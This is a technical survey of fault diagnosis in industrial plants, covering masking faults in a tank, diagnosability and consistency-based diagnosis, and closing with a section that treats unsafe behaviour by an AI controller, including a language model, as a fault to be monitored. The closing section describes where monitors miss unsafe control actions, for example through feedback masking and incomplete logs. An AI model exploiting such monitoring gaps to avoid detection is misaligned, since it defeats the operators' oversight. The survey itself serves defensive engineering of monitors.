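The toy plant's healthy-looking double fault has a counterpart in the tank, where the reading y is the true level h plus the sensor's error b. A monitor can compare the flows with the change in the reading:

r = q_in − q_out − A · dy/dt

This residual is a flow rather than a level. By conservation of volume, q_in − q_out equals A · dh/dt + q_leak. The reading changes at the rate dh/dt + db/dt. Subtracting leaves

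r = q_leak − A · db/dt.

If the tank is smaller than before, with a base of 2 square metres, and the metered flows in and out are equal, a leak of 0.02 cubic metres a minute alone gives r = 0.02. A sensor that drifts upward by 0.01 metres a minute alone gives r = −0.02. With both faults, r is zero because the true level falls by 0.01 metres a minute and the sensor's error grows at the same rate, so the reading doesn't change.

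Unlike a leak that feedback control hides, this combination also leaves the inlet flow and valve command unchanged, because the controller receives a steady reading at the target and so does not move the valve. Starting from 2 metres, the tank would be empty after 200 minutes. The log would have to change at that point, because liquid could no longer leave faster than it entered.

This exact cancellation is unlikely to last in a real tank. The flow through a hole near the base is roughly proportional to the square root of the depth, so when the level has fallen by a metre, to half its original depth, the leak is about 29% smaller. If the drift continues at the same rate, r is then about −0.006 cubic metres a minute. The monitor will detect this only if its magnitude exceeds the noise threshold. Even then, if the monitor assumes a single fault, it will report a slow upward drift and miss the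 leak.

A single residual is not enough to identify a fault, even when only one is present. A sensor that drifts downward by 0.01 metres a minute gives r = 0.02, the same value as the leak. The residual provides only one equation for two unknowns, the leak and the drift.

A second, independent level sensor gives another equation. Let r₁ and r₂ be the residuals calculated from the two sensors, in cubic metres per minute.

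| Condition | r₁ | r₂ | Reading 1 minus reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | constant |
| Leak | 0.02 | 0.02 | constant |
| Sensor 1 drifts up | −0.02 | 0 | grows 1 cm a minute |
| Leak, and sensor 1 drifts up | 0 | 0.02 | grows 1 cm a minute |
| Sensor 2 drifts down | 0 | 0.02 | grows 1 cm a minute |

If sensor 2 is reliable, its residual reveals the leak, and the growing gap between the readings is the drift in sensor 1. But as the last row shows, a downward drift in sensor 2 alone produces the same figures as the leak and the upward drift in sensor 1 together. The monitor can still detect that something is wrong, which it could not do with one sensor. If the leak and the drift in sensor 1 are the real faults, though, a monitor that favours single-fault explanations will identify sensor 2 as faulty, and the maintenance crew will replace a working instrument while the tank goes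 on leaking.

The sensors must also fail independently. If the same deposit makes both drift upward by 0.01 metres a minute while the tank leaks, both residuals are zero and the readings agree.

A third sensor resolves the last two rows, provided that at most one of the three drifts. At least two sensors then agree on the leak, and any that disagrees is faulty. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) examines such limits in general for the sensors and software that machines such as self-driving cars use to recognise their surroundings. It defines κ-diagnosability in terms of the maximum number of simultaneous failures, κ, that a monitor can correctly identify. In one example with six possible failures, two tests fail, and several combinations of failures could be responsible. Only one combination has two failures or fewer, so a monitor that assumes at most two failures can identify it.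 That diagnosis is certain only if three or more failures cannot occur together.

### Algebraic signatures for nonlinear plants

In the tank, the equation for r makes it obvious which faults cancel. This is much harder to see in a nonlinear plant, and Verdière and Orange (2017), in *Diagnosability and detectability of multiple faults in nonlinear models*, use computer algebra to work it out. Their three-step method applies to faults of constant size in plants whose equations are ratios of polynomials or can be rewritten in that form.

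1. Eliminate every variable that no sensor measures. This leaves equations in the inputs, the outputs and their rates of change, with coefficients that depend on the plant's parameters and on the faults.
2. For each fault set, use the formulas for the coefficients to find polynomials that equal zero whenever that fault set is present. After removing any that are zero for every fault set, the rest form the algebraic signature.
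3. For each fault set, work out which entries of the signature must be zero and which cannot be, given the known limits on the parameters and faults.

If some entry must be zero for one fault set and cannot be zero for another, a monitor can tell the two apart.

Verdière and Orange apply this method to two tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and the only sensor is at the upper tank's outlet. The pump may have a constant offset f₁, the sensor may have a constant offset f₂, and a deposit may clog a fraction f₃ of the pipe. Eliminating the tank levels leaves one equation with four coefficients, from which the method finds six signature entries.

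One entry is proportional to p₁p₅f₁ + p₂f₂, where p₁, p₂ and p₅ are positive constants of the plant. Pump and sensor offsets of opposite sign can cancel in this entry, so a monitor that relied on it alone could miss both. Three of the other entries simplify to

−2f₂,

p₂p₅((1 − f₃)² − 1),

−2p₁p₅²(1 − f₃)²f₁.

If the clog is only partial, each of these is zero exactly when its own fault is absent, so together they distinguish all eight fault sets.

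The limit on clogging is essential because a completely blocked pipe (f₃ = 1) would make the pump's entry zero whatever the pump did, hiding any pump fault. The limit also excludes f₃ = 2, which would make the clogging entry zero but has no physical meaning.

Limits on the faults can also help with the single-sensor tank. A leak cannot be negative. If an engineer also knows that the sensor can only drift downward, both terms in r = q_leak − A · db/dt are zero or positive and cannot cancel. The monitor can then always detect that something has failed, but it cannot identify which fault it is.

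A monitor can detect a fault without being able to determine its size. In one of Verdière and Orange's examples, faults of size 0.5 and 1.5 give identical coefficients, so no monitor could distinguish the two sizes, but these coefficients differ from those of the healthy case.

In a simulation of the two tanks, Verdière and Orange introduced faults after 20 seconds and sampled the plant every half second, with slight noise. The program detected a fault within half a second in all eight cases and identified the fault set within three seconds in seven of them. In the other case, which combined a pump offset with a 70% clog, it recognised the clog after half a second but took 11 seconds to identify both faults. This may be because a 70% clog multiplies the pump's entry in the formula by 0.09. None of the eight cases had all three faults, and the pump and sensor offsets were both positive whenever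 they occurred together, so the simulation did not test the combination that cancels.

The method also needs the plant's measurements to change over time. The monitor has to estimate all four coefficients from them, and constant measurements fit many different values. In the simulation, the controller followed a square wave, which kept the level changing. The pump enters the model as p₁(u + f₁), where u is its command. If u never changes and p₁ is unknown, no measurement can distinguish an offset in the pump from a different value of p₁. A controller that holds the plant perfectly steady therefore removes information that the monitor needs. Verdière and Orange state that the fault sets are separable for any input, and without knowing p₁, but their algebra takes the four coefficients as given.

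### Checking a plant component by component

The combined model of a large plant may be too big to search, but checking each component separately is not enough. *Distributed Analysis for Diagnosability in Concurrent Systems* (Ponce de León, Bonigo and Brandán Briones, 2015) gives an example of two components, C and D, that are each diagnosable alone but not together. On its own, D eventually produces events that reveal its fault. When the two run together, C can repeat one of its own events forever while D waits, so those revealing events never occur.

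Earlier methods for distributed plants usually assumed that a fault could occur in only one component. Ponce de León and colleagues allow the same fault in several components, and test each component together with fault-free versions of all the others. The whole plant can be diagnosable only if every one of these combinations is. They also prove that the plant is diagnosable if every combination is diagnosable and so is each component alone.

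The proof assumes that every event shared between components is observable, that the plant never stops, and that it has no loop of unobservable events. The first assumption explains why tests with one faulty component can be enough. Suppose a healthy run of the whole plant and a run with the fault in several components produce the same log. Because the log contains everything that passes between the components, one can keep the faulty behaviour of a single component, replace the behaviour of the others with their part of the healthy run, and still get the same log. This new run and the healthy run form an ambiguous pair with only one faulty component, which those tests would have found.

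The tank with one sensor does not meet this condition. The leak is in the tank and the drift is in the sensor, and these two components share the true level, which is never logged. The problem can be worse when components communicate through hidden events and each site has only its own log. Ye and Dague showed in 2012 that diagnosability is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every such system whether its faults can be diagnosed.

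Where the conditions hold, this approach can be much faster than the classic method. The prototype tool of Ponce de León and colleagues took 0.17 seconds to find that a plant with three components was not diagnosable, while the classic method had not finished after more than 24 hours. Such a plant suits this approach because the tool can stop at the first combination that fails. For a diagnosable plant, it has to check every combination, though it can do so in parallel. On a small diagnosable example with two components, it was eight or nine times as fast as the classic method.

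The saving depends on whether the engineer is testing for a fault that many components share or one that is specific to a single component. A "fault-free" version lacks only the fault under test. If the same fault can occur in many components, removing it from all but one shrinks the model, and the test shows whether a monitor can detect that the fault has occurred somewhere. If each component has its own distinct fault, removing the pump's fault leaves the valve's model unchanged. The test must then search the whole plant, and Ponce de León and colleagues acknowledge that it takes as long as the classic method.

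Modelling the neighbouring components as fault-free to recover the saving brings back the single-fault assumption. Suppose a pump's wear can be detected only from low flow after a valve opens, and the controller logs every command and every opening. Either fault can be diagnosed alone, because a worn pump produces low flow and a valve jammed shut leaves a command in the log with no opening after it. But if the valve jams before the worn pump has run, the flow never starts. The monitor can then report the jammed valve but not the wear, because the log is the same whether or not the pump is worn.

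## Working out which set of faults explains the evidence

Once a plant is running, its monitor must use a batch of test results to identify which sets of faults could have produced them. Several sets often fit, so it must also estimate which is most likely.

### Combining fault signatures

A fault signature is the pattern of tests that a fault, or a set of faults, triggers. Suppose a plant has three tests, with 1 marking a test that triggers and 0 one that does not. Fault 1 has the signature 110, fault 2 has 011 and fault 3 has 111. The usual way to predict the signature of a fault set is a logical OR, in which a test triggers if any fault in the set would trigger it alone. Faults 1 and 2 together then give 111, the same as fault 3. Adding fault 1, fault 2 or both to fault 3 also gives 111, so five different fault sets fit that result. A monitor that assumes a single fault would report fault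 3 in all five cases.

To identify every fault set under the OR rule, an engineer needs a test for each fault that only that fault triggers. If a fault has no such test, adding it to all the others does not change the test results. The tank with two level sensors does not meet this requirement. Its first two tests compare each sensor with the metered flows, and its third compares the sensors with each other. A leak gives 110, drift in the first sensor gives 101 and drift in the second gives 011. These single faults can be told apart, but every pair of them gives 111.

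The OR rule assumes that one fault never cancels another's effect on a test, but in the tank a leak and an upward drift can cancel. Roos (1993), in *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis*, considers such compensation very unlikely when a component's output can take many values. Digital circuits are an exception, because a second error can flip a two-valued signal back to the correct value. The tank's level can take many values, but a leak and a drift only have to match approximately to cancel, because the monitor ignores residuals below its noise threshold.

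### Conflicts and hitting sets

Two 1987 papers in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* set out a method now known as consistency-based diagnosis. It uses only a model of how each component behaves when working properly, so it needs no fault signatures.

Suppose the tank's first level sensor disagrees with the metered flows, the second sensor agrees with them, and the gap between the two readings keeps growing. The flow meters are accurate, as before. If the first sensor and the tank were both working, the sensor would agree with the flows, so either the sensor or the tank is faulty, or both are. The set {first sensor, tank} is a conflict, meaning a set of components that cannot all be working. The growing gap gives a second conflict, {first sensor, second sensor}.

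An explanation must include at least one component from every conflict. A set that does so is a hitting set, and it is minimal if no component can be removed without missing a conflict. These two conflicts have two minimal hitting sets, {level sensor} and {tank, second sensor}. The pair fits the readings if the second sensor's upward drift masks a leak.

The OR rule would have excluded that pair, because it predicts 111 for a leak with a drifting second sensor, but the monitor observed 101. Under this rule, a test that does not trigger rules out every fault that would trigger it alone. In consistency-based diagnosis, a reading that matches the prediction does not rule out a fault in any component, so combinations in which one fault masks another remain possible.

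Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, put this into logic. Let SD be the description of the system, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components Δ for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∉ Δ}

contains no contradiction. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. If all the components in a conflict were assumed healthy, they would contradict the observations, so a diagnosis has to include at least one of them.

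The description only has to cover what each component does when it is working normally, so the method can locate a fault that nobody has seen before, such as a sensor failing in a new way. But it can also return faults that are physically impossible. If the level reading rose faster than the flows allowed, the method would return a faulty tank as readily as a faulty sensor, although a leak cannot add liquid. In Reiter's logic, an engineer can add rules about how a component can fail, for example that a faulty tank can only lose liquid.

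*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program called the General Diagnostic Engine. Its example is a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each of which should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should output 12. A2 does, but A1 outputs 10.

The wrong sum gives the conflict {A1, M1, M2}. The correct sum leads to a second conflict, {A1, A2, M1, M3}. If A1 and M1 work, M2 must have output 4, and then a working M3 and A2 would produce 10 instead of 12.

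The program updates its explanations as each conflict arrives:

1. It starts with the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken.
2. The first conflict replaces this with {A1}, {M1} and {M2}.
3. {A1} and {M1} already include a component from the second conflict, but {M2} does not. The program therefore extends {M2} with each component of that conflict in turn.
4. It discards {A1, M2} and {M1, M2}, because each contains a smaller explanation.

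This leaves {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. Both pairs involve masking, because the other component in each pair has to cancel M2's error in the second sum.

The model doesn't restrict how a faulty component behaves, so adding faulty components to an explanation never makes it inconsistent. The four minimal sets therefore represent all the larger sets that contain them. They cover 27 of the 32 possible combinations of working and broken components, so the two conflicts have excluded only five.

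### The number of candidates

A plant with 20 fault types has 1,048,575 non-empty fault sets, but only 1,350 of them contain three faults or fewer. If each fault is independently present with a probability of 1%, more than three are present about once in 23,000 cases. A monitor that considers only sets of up to three faults therefore rarely excludes the true set, as long as the faults are independent.

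Working from conflicts avoids listing every set of faults, but finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Roos uses a shortcut that focuses on the components that appear in the most conflicts and ignores those that appear to be working, based on a correct reading. In the worst case, the shortcut's running time grows with the square of the number of components.

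The shortcut can miss a double fault. In one of Roos's examples, two generators feed a diode bridge that delivers power if either generator works. An indicator shows whether the second generator can supply power. If the bridge has no output and the indicator shows no supply, the shortcut focuses on the second generator and the bridge. It leaves out the first generator, even though the failure of the two generators would explain both observations. Roos acknowledges that this focus is too narrow.

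### Ranking the explanations

The General Diagnostic Engine ranks explanations using the probability that each component fails, which is enough if the failures are independent. Suppose the tank and its two level sensors each have a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty. The probability that only the first sensor is faulty is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.0098. The probability that only the tank and the second sensor are faulty is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0001. The single fault is therefore 99 times as likely as the pair.

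For the pair to produce the observed readings, the drift must also match the leak. If only one drift in 20 would match closely enough, the single fault becomes almost 2,000 times as likely as the pair.

A common cause has the opposite effect. Suppose a careless repair damages both the tank and the second sensor in one case in 1,000. Even before considering whether the drift matches the leak, this makes the pair about 11 times as likely as before, so the single fault is only nine times as likely as the pair. If it did so in one case in 100, the two explanations would be about equally likely. An engineer who leaves out common causes will be too confident in single faults.

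The preference for fewer faults also depends on how much fault rates vary. Roos justifies this preference by assuming that the smallest fault probability is much larger than the square of the largest, and considers probabilities of around one in ten billion. When some faults have a probability of 1 in 100, a pair of them is more likely than any single fault rarer than 1 in 10,000.

De Kleer and Williams assume that a measured quantity keeps its value, which rules out faults that come and go. In *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Abreu and van Gemund describe a common remedy, a parameter g for the probability that a faulty component behaves correctly. If a faulty gauge sticks in one filling out of ten, g is 0.9 and the gauge has a 35% chance of getting through ten fillings without sticking, so ten good fillings are weak evidence that it is healthy. If g were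 0.5, the chance would be 0.1% and the evidence would be much stronger. Abreu and van Gemund point out that g is usually unknown in advance and that a poor estimate can greatly reduce the accuracy of the diagnosis.

When the top explanations are too close in probability to act on, the monitor can request another measurement. The General Diagnostic Engine chooses the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty, measured by the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each explanation. In the circuit, the best choice is the output of M1, because only this measurement can separate the two most likely explanations, {A1} and {M1}.

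In the tank example, a technician could measure the depth by hand. If the measurement matches the second sensor, the first sensor is faulty, and if it matches the first sensor, both the tank and the second sensor are faulty. The measurement removes about 0.08 bits of uncertainty when the odds are 99 to 1. The common cause changes the odds to 9 to 1, and the measurement then removes about 0.47 bits, almost six times as much.

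### How many faults a monitor can identify

Even a very likely explanation can be wrong. A system is κ-diagnosable if a monitor can identify any set of κ or fewer faults, and guaranteeing this requires enough tests that check one another.

The idea comes from 1967 work by Preparata, Metze and Chien on computers with many processors that test each other. In their model, a healthy processor always tests its neighbours correctly, while a faulty one may give any result. *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) restates a 1984 theorem by Dahbura and Masson. Under this theorem, a monitor can always distinguish two fault sets if and only if some processor outside both sets is linked to a processor in only one of them. The outside processor is healthy under either explanation, so its test result can show which one is correct.

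This theorem implies that identifying κ faults takes at least 2κ + 1 processors. With only 2κ, each half's tests may report the other half as faulty. Either half could then be the faulty one, and there is no processor outside both halves whose tests could distinguish the two explanations. If every processor tests every other, 2κ + 1 processors are enough, because two sets of at most κ faults always leave at least one processor outside both.

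Even with fewer links, each processor must have at least κ neighbours. Otherwise, all of them could be faulty, and no reliable result would show whether the processor was faulty too.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* applies these conditions to tests that compare two outputs, such as the obstacles that a car's camera and radar detect. It defines three kinds of test. Its experimental driving system uses 18 tests and has a different guarantee for each kind.

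| Kind of test | When it can be wrong | Faults guaranteed identifiable |
|---|---|---|
| OR | never | 5 |
| Weak-OR | may pass if everything it checks is faulty | 3 |
| Weaker-OR | may pass whenever there is a fault | 0 |

The guarantee does not hold in the last row because a single fault can leave every test passing, as in a healthy system. Tests that compare a residual with a threshold have this weakness because a small enough fault leaves the residual below the threshold.

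A probabilistic model can take such errors into account. In the "noisy-OR" model, each fault i in a test's scope has a probability dᵢ of triggering the test when present, and a probability aᵢ of causing a false alarm when absent. The test passes only if none of them triggers it. If a test covers two possible faults, each with d = 0.9 and a = 0.05, it passes 90% of the time when both are absent, 9.5% when one is present and 1% when both are. As long as d is larger than a, a second fault can only make the test more likely to trigger, so the model cannot represent faults that cancel out, such as a leak and a drift that hide each other.

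*Monitoring of Perception Systems* compares several monitors in a driving simulator. A probabilistic monitor that evaluates all the tests together correctly determined whether each possible fault was present or absent in 93.3% of cases. Choosing the smallest set of faults that explained the failed tests gave 91.1% accuracy, and a simple rule that attributed the fault to the less reliable of two disagreeing components gave 92.4%.

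The probabilistic monitor was worse than the smallest-set method at detecting whether any fault was present, with an accuracy of 76.7% compared with 89.1%. It sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm, whereas the smallest-set method reports a fault whenever any test fails. A plant may therefore need one rule for raising an alarm and another for choosing which equipment to inspect.

For unreliable tests, the study replaces certainty with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. A system is (γ, p)-PAC-diagnosable with a given monitor if the monitor makes at most γ mistakes with a probability of at least p. A mistake is a fault that it misses or wrongly reports. The definition concerns single cases, but the study's main theorem limits the average. If a monitor makes m mistakes per case on W labelled cases, and there are N possible faults, then with a probability of at least 1 −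 δ

long-run average ≤ m + N √(ln(2/δ) / 2W).

The labelled cases must be independent samples of the conditions the monitor will face, and they should not include its training data. With 20 possible faults, 1,000 cases and a measured average of 0.3 mistakes per case, the upper limit on the true average is about 1.16 at 95% confidence. Halving the margin between the measured average and this limit would take 4,000 cases.

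The study then derives a guarantee for single cases from this theorem, but the step is invalid. For example, a monitor that gets all 20 faults wrong in one case in 100 and makes no mistakes otherwise averages 0.2 mistakes per case. Its chance of making at most one mistake in a case is 99% however much data there is, but the derived formula implies that this chance approaches 100% as the data grows.

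### Learned detectors and clusters of faults

A conflict arises when observations contradict a prediction, which can come from a model learned from data, such as a neural network, instead of an engineer's equation. Tematelewo (2024) tries this with networks of rain gauges in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*. A gauge blocked by debris reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading. Its readings may therefore look normal on their own, so the monitor has to compare them with those of neighbouring gauges.

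The models learn from fault-free records how much rain to expect at each gauge, given the readings at others. If a reading is too improbable, that gauge, one or more of its neighbours, or both may be faulty. The method repeats the check, leaving out each possible combination of neighbours in turn, to find which removals restore consistency. It then searches for the smallest set of faulty gauges that would explain all the inconsistencies.

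In a worked example with five gauges, a to e, gauges a and b are blocked and the others report rain. Gauge d looks suspicious because its two neighbours are both blocked. Without a model of any fault, the search finds two explanations of equal size, {a, b} and {a, d}. Choosing between them requires knowing how gauges fail. Tematelewo chooses {a, b} because d has recorded rain, which a blocked gauge cannot do.

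This strict version performed poorly in tests because a fixed threshold turned every reading into a yes or no. Two softer versions give each gauge a weight, which starts at 1 and falls if the gauge's reading disagrees with the others. They then recalculate every prediction using these weights, and repeat until the weights settle. With Tematelewo's settings, the printed update rule cannot lower a weight below 0.6, so even a clearly blocked gauge keeps some influence.

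Tematelewo replaced real readings with zeros to simulate blocked gauges at 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya. It compared the methods' average delay in detecting a blockage when they missed no more than 5% of blocked gauges. When gauges failed independently in Oklahoma, with false alarms allowed on up to 10% of healthy gauges, the method already used in the Kenyan network was fastest at 23 days, while the softer versions took 36 and 44 days. The existing method predicts each gauge's reading from at most five neighbours, which works well while most of those neighbours are healthy.

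The ranking changed when neighbouring gauges failed together, as they might in a dust storm. This table gives the delays in days for clusters surrounded by working gauges in Oklahoma, with the same limits on errors.

| Method | 4 gauges | 6 gauges | 8 gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing method, up to five neighbours | 67 | failed | failed |
| Gaussian model, all gauges | 76 | 60 | 54 |
| Gaussian model that also lowers suspicious weights | 71 | 47 | 42 |

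"Failed" means the method could not meet both error limits. Most of the improvement on large clusters came from using distant gauges, since the plain Gaussian model already succeeded where the existing method failed. Reducing the influence of suspect gauges then saved another 12 or 13 days.

These delays would be far too long for a plant, but many plant sensors can be checked continuously, whereas a blocked gauge can be detected only when it rains. Tematelewo recommends running the existing method alongside the softer ones, so that either can raise an alarm. This still would not have covered every case, because no method met the limits in the smaller Kenyan network when four or five gauges at the edge failed together, even with false alarms on up to 20% of healthy gauges. Gauges at the edge then have few healthy neighbours to be compared with.

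## Unsafe behaviour by the AI controller as a kind of fault

The methods described so far deal with equipment faults. They apply to the AI controller only if its unsafe behaviour can count as a fault.

Unsafe behaviour by an AI controller often does not count as a fault under the usual definition, because a fault is a lasting change in a component and the controller may not have changed. If a neural network with fixed weights overfills a tank today, it would have done the same on its first day given the same readings. The behaviour may also be temporary, since the same network may act safely an hour later when the tank is at a different level.

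The theory of diagnosability requires only a model of the plant's possible runs and a property that stays true of a run once it becomes true. Examples are "a leak has opened" and "the controller has broken the limit", which stays true even if the level comes back down a minute later. An engineer can therefore treat unsafe behaviour as a fault for the purpose of diagnosis, provided it is precisely defined.

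### Three definitions of unsafe behaviour

The simplest definition of unsafe behaviour is a forbidden action. The *STPA Handbook* (Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, 2018), which sets out a method for finding hazards in a design, defines a control action as unsafe if it would lead to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case conditions. A controller can act unsafely by giving a command, failing to give one, giving one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applying one for too long or too short a time. Context matters because an automatic brake command that is correct when an aircraft lands is dangerous during take-off.

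The context must be the actual state of the system, not the state the controller has inferred. For the tank, a forbidden action might be "opening the inlet valve while the true level is above 3.9 metres". The action is unsafe even if a high-level switch would stop the flow, because the switch might fail. Such actions are hard for a monitor to detect because it logs every valve command but never receives the true level. A list of forbidden actions can also miss harm that builds up over many steps, none of which is dangerous alone.

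A forbidden trajectory covers such a series of steps. Engineers can write one in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how signals change over time. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this rule for a simulated wind turbine:

G[30, 630] F[0, 5] |θ − θ_d| ≤ 1.6

At every moment between 30 and 630 seconds (G), the blade angle θ must come within 1.6 of its target θ_d at some point in the next 5 seconds (F). The angle can therefore stay outside this range for three seconds without breaking the rule, but not for six, although the two cases may look identical at any single instant.

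A forbidden action is a special case of a trajectory rule, one that a single step can break. The tank's 4-metre limit is also a trajectory rule, but it applies to the tank, not the controller. If the inlet valve jams open, the level can pass 4 metres even while the controller is commanding the valve to shut. A rule for the controller has to refer to its commands, for example that it must command the valve to shut within a minute of the level passing 3.8 metres.

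The remaining definition of unsafe behaviour is departure from a reference policy. The monitor feeds the same readings to a trusted controller and compares the two sets of commands, using the difference as a residual for decisions. This needs no hidden information, but a departure is not always unsafe. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026), an AI supervisor ran a simulated plant's reactant feed about 19% below the level that an engineered controller chose. Peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa under the AI and 2,797 kPa under the engineered controller, so the AI kept slightly further from the 3,000 kPa trip limit. Agreement with the reference does not guarantee safety either, because a trusted controller that receives a false level reading will also overfill the tank.

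A trajectory rule is therefore the best definition for diagnosis, because it describes what must not happen. A departure from the reference is evidence that the controller may be about to break such a rule.

### Running the rule beside the plant

A second automaton that tracks a trajectory rule turns the rule into an event in the plant model. Jeron, Marchand and Cordier (2006) call such automata supervision patterns in *Motifs de surveillance pour le diagnostic de systèmes à événements discrets*. They keep the pattern separate from the plant model and check diagnosability with standard operations on the two automata.

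For the tank that fills and drains between two marks, a rule might forbid the controller from starting a second filling of a leaking tank. The rule allows one filling because the timeout during that filling is the first sign of the leak. Each "low" starts a filling, so the tracking automaton needs four states.

| Rule state | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| a | No leak | leak → b |
| b | Leak, no filling started since | low → c |
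| c | One filling started since the leak | low → d |
| d | Second filling started, rule broken | stays in d |

The two automata then run together. A leak takes the pair from 2a to 3b, then "low" takes it to 4c, "timeout" to 5c, "high" to 3c, and the next "low" to 4d. Five plant states and four rule states make 20 pairs, but only nine can occur. Entering d is the event "unsafe behaviour". The twin-plant test can treat this event like any other fault by comparing a run that reaches d with one that does not.

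If the controller logs its timeouts, the log at the moment of the violation ends with "low", "timeout", "high", "low". Every run that fits this log has a leak before the earlier "low", so the monitor can confirm the violation immediately. If the controller does not log its timeouts, the log alternates between "high" and "low" forever, as it would for a healthy tank. The log still records every filling, but the monitor cannot tell from it whether any of them broke the rule.

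In *Diagnosis of supervision patterns on bounded labeled Petri nets by Model Checking*, Pencolé and Subias (2018) give a monitor of this kind three possible verdicts. The pattern is "certain" if every run that fits the log contains it, "safe" if none does, and "ambiguous" otherwise. In their example, the log records only the events c and d, and the monitor checks for two patterns of hidden events, a followed by b and a followed by e. After "d, d", both patterns are ambiguous. After "c, d, d, c", the first is certain and the second is safe.

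An existing model checker, a program that searches all the runs of a model, can compute these verdicts. Adding a rule does not require changing the plant model. In this version, extra events between the listed ones never undo a match, so the rule "no filling between an alarm and a reset" needs a more general tracking automaton, in which the reset leads back to the starting state.

### How unsafe behaviour differs from equipment failure

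A controller's error may appear only for a narrow range of readings and disappear before anyone investigates, whereas a jammed valve is usually still jammed at the next inspection. A language model may not repeat the error even when given the same readings, because its output is partly random. Hours of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence that the controller is safe. The monitor has to assess the controller separately at each point in time, as *A Unified Framework for Runtime Verification and Model-Based Diagnosis in LOLA* suggests for network routers that fail intermittently.

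Unsafe behaviour may also have no fixed signature. The tank's residual compares the metered flows with the change in level, so it tests the equipment rather than the controller's decisions. If the controller overfills a healthy tank, the level reading rises by the amount expected from the flows and the residual stays at zero, so a monitor that relies on residuals alone will miss the overflow.

The controller reacts to equipment faults, so its unsafe behaviour is not independent of them. If the level sensor drifts low in 1% of service intervals and every low drift leads the controller to overfill the tank, both problems occur together in 1% of intervals. A monitor that multiplies the separate probabilities will badly underestimate how often they occur together, as it would for equipment faults that share a cause.

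Feedback can hide the symptoms of faults, including unsafe behaviour by the controller. Much of the evidence comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. Its reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper turn four gases into two liquid products. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can adjust. *SensorSCAN* (2022) describes its standard faults, which include sudden changes in process conditions, a slow drift in reaction rates and sticking valves. The plant is unstable without control, so nearly every experiment includes feedback.

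In one of these tests, the temperature of the cooling water entering the condenser changes suddenly. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) reports that the control loops return the separator to its normal temperature in about ten hours. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) uses the term "back-to-control" for faults in which the measurements recover but some adjusted variables stay outside their normal range. A monitor should still report these faults, because the plant has used up some of its ability to compensate.

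Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, tested a severe fault, the loss of one of the plant's feeds. They added a small random signal to one set point and measured how three variables responded in ten normal runs and ten faulty ones. In the published plots for reactor pressure and the cooling valve, the faulty response lies inside the 95% band for normal operation, but a statistical test that combined all three variables separated the faulty runs from the normal ones (p < 0.001). The test showed no difference when only the cooling water temperature had changed and the controller had compensated.

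The comparison gives the combined test an advantage, because that test used ten runs of each kind while each plot shows a single faulty response. A simpler standard statistic that combines variables also rose after the feed loss. The plant's flow meter on the lost feed should have shown the loss directly, but it was not one of the three signals. A monitor therefore needs flows and commands as well as the controlled variables.

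The controller's commands also help to distinguish a failure from a bad decision. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compares an attack that manipulates a process variable with a disturbance in the same feed. The plant behaves almost identically in both cases and shuts down after 17 hours and 43 minutes, when the liquid in the stripper runs too low. A controller that wrongly closed the feed valve could have the same effect, and a reliable record of its commands would be the quickest way to check whether it had done so.

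### A controller that errs and one that was misled

The *STPA Handbook* separates two main causes of unsafe actions: the controller has a flawed method of choosing actions, or it has wrong information about the plant, perhaps because of incorrect feedback. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disabled its thruster in the air. The software worked as designed, but its stored information wrongly indicated that the craft had landed.

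A drifting sensor can mislead a tank's controller into breaking a 4-metre level limit. If the sensor reads 3.8 metres when the true level is 4.3 metres, the tank is over the limit, but the controller's commands would have been safe if the reading had been correct. If the sensor is accurate and the controller lets the reading rise to 4.3 metres, the controller has erred. Both faults are present when the controller lets a drifting sensor's reading rise to 4.1 metres.

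A monitor can distinguish between these cases if it has a second, independent measurement of the level and a sensor on the valve. In each row of the table, the true level is above the limit.

| Reading the controller received | Independent level | Valve command | Valve position | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m | 4.3 m | open | open | The sensor misled the controller |
| 4.3 m | 4.3 m | open | open | The controller erred |
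| 4.1 m | 4.6 m | open | open | The controller erred and the sensor has drifted |
| 4.3 m | 4.3 m | shut in time | open | The valve has failed |

Without the independent level, the monitor cannot distinguish the first row from safe operation at 3.8 metres. Without the valve position, it could mistake a failed valve for a leak at the inlet or a faulty flow meter. The log must also contain the exact readings that reached the controller, because a filtered or delayed copy may differ. If the controller is a language model, the log should also include its output, since running the model again may produce a different answer.

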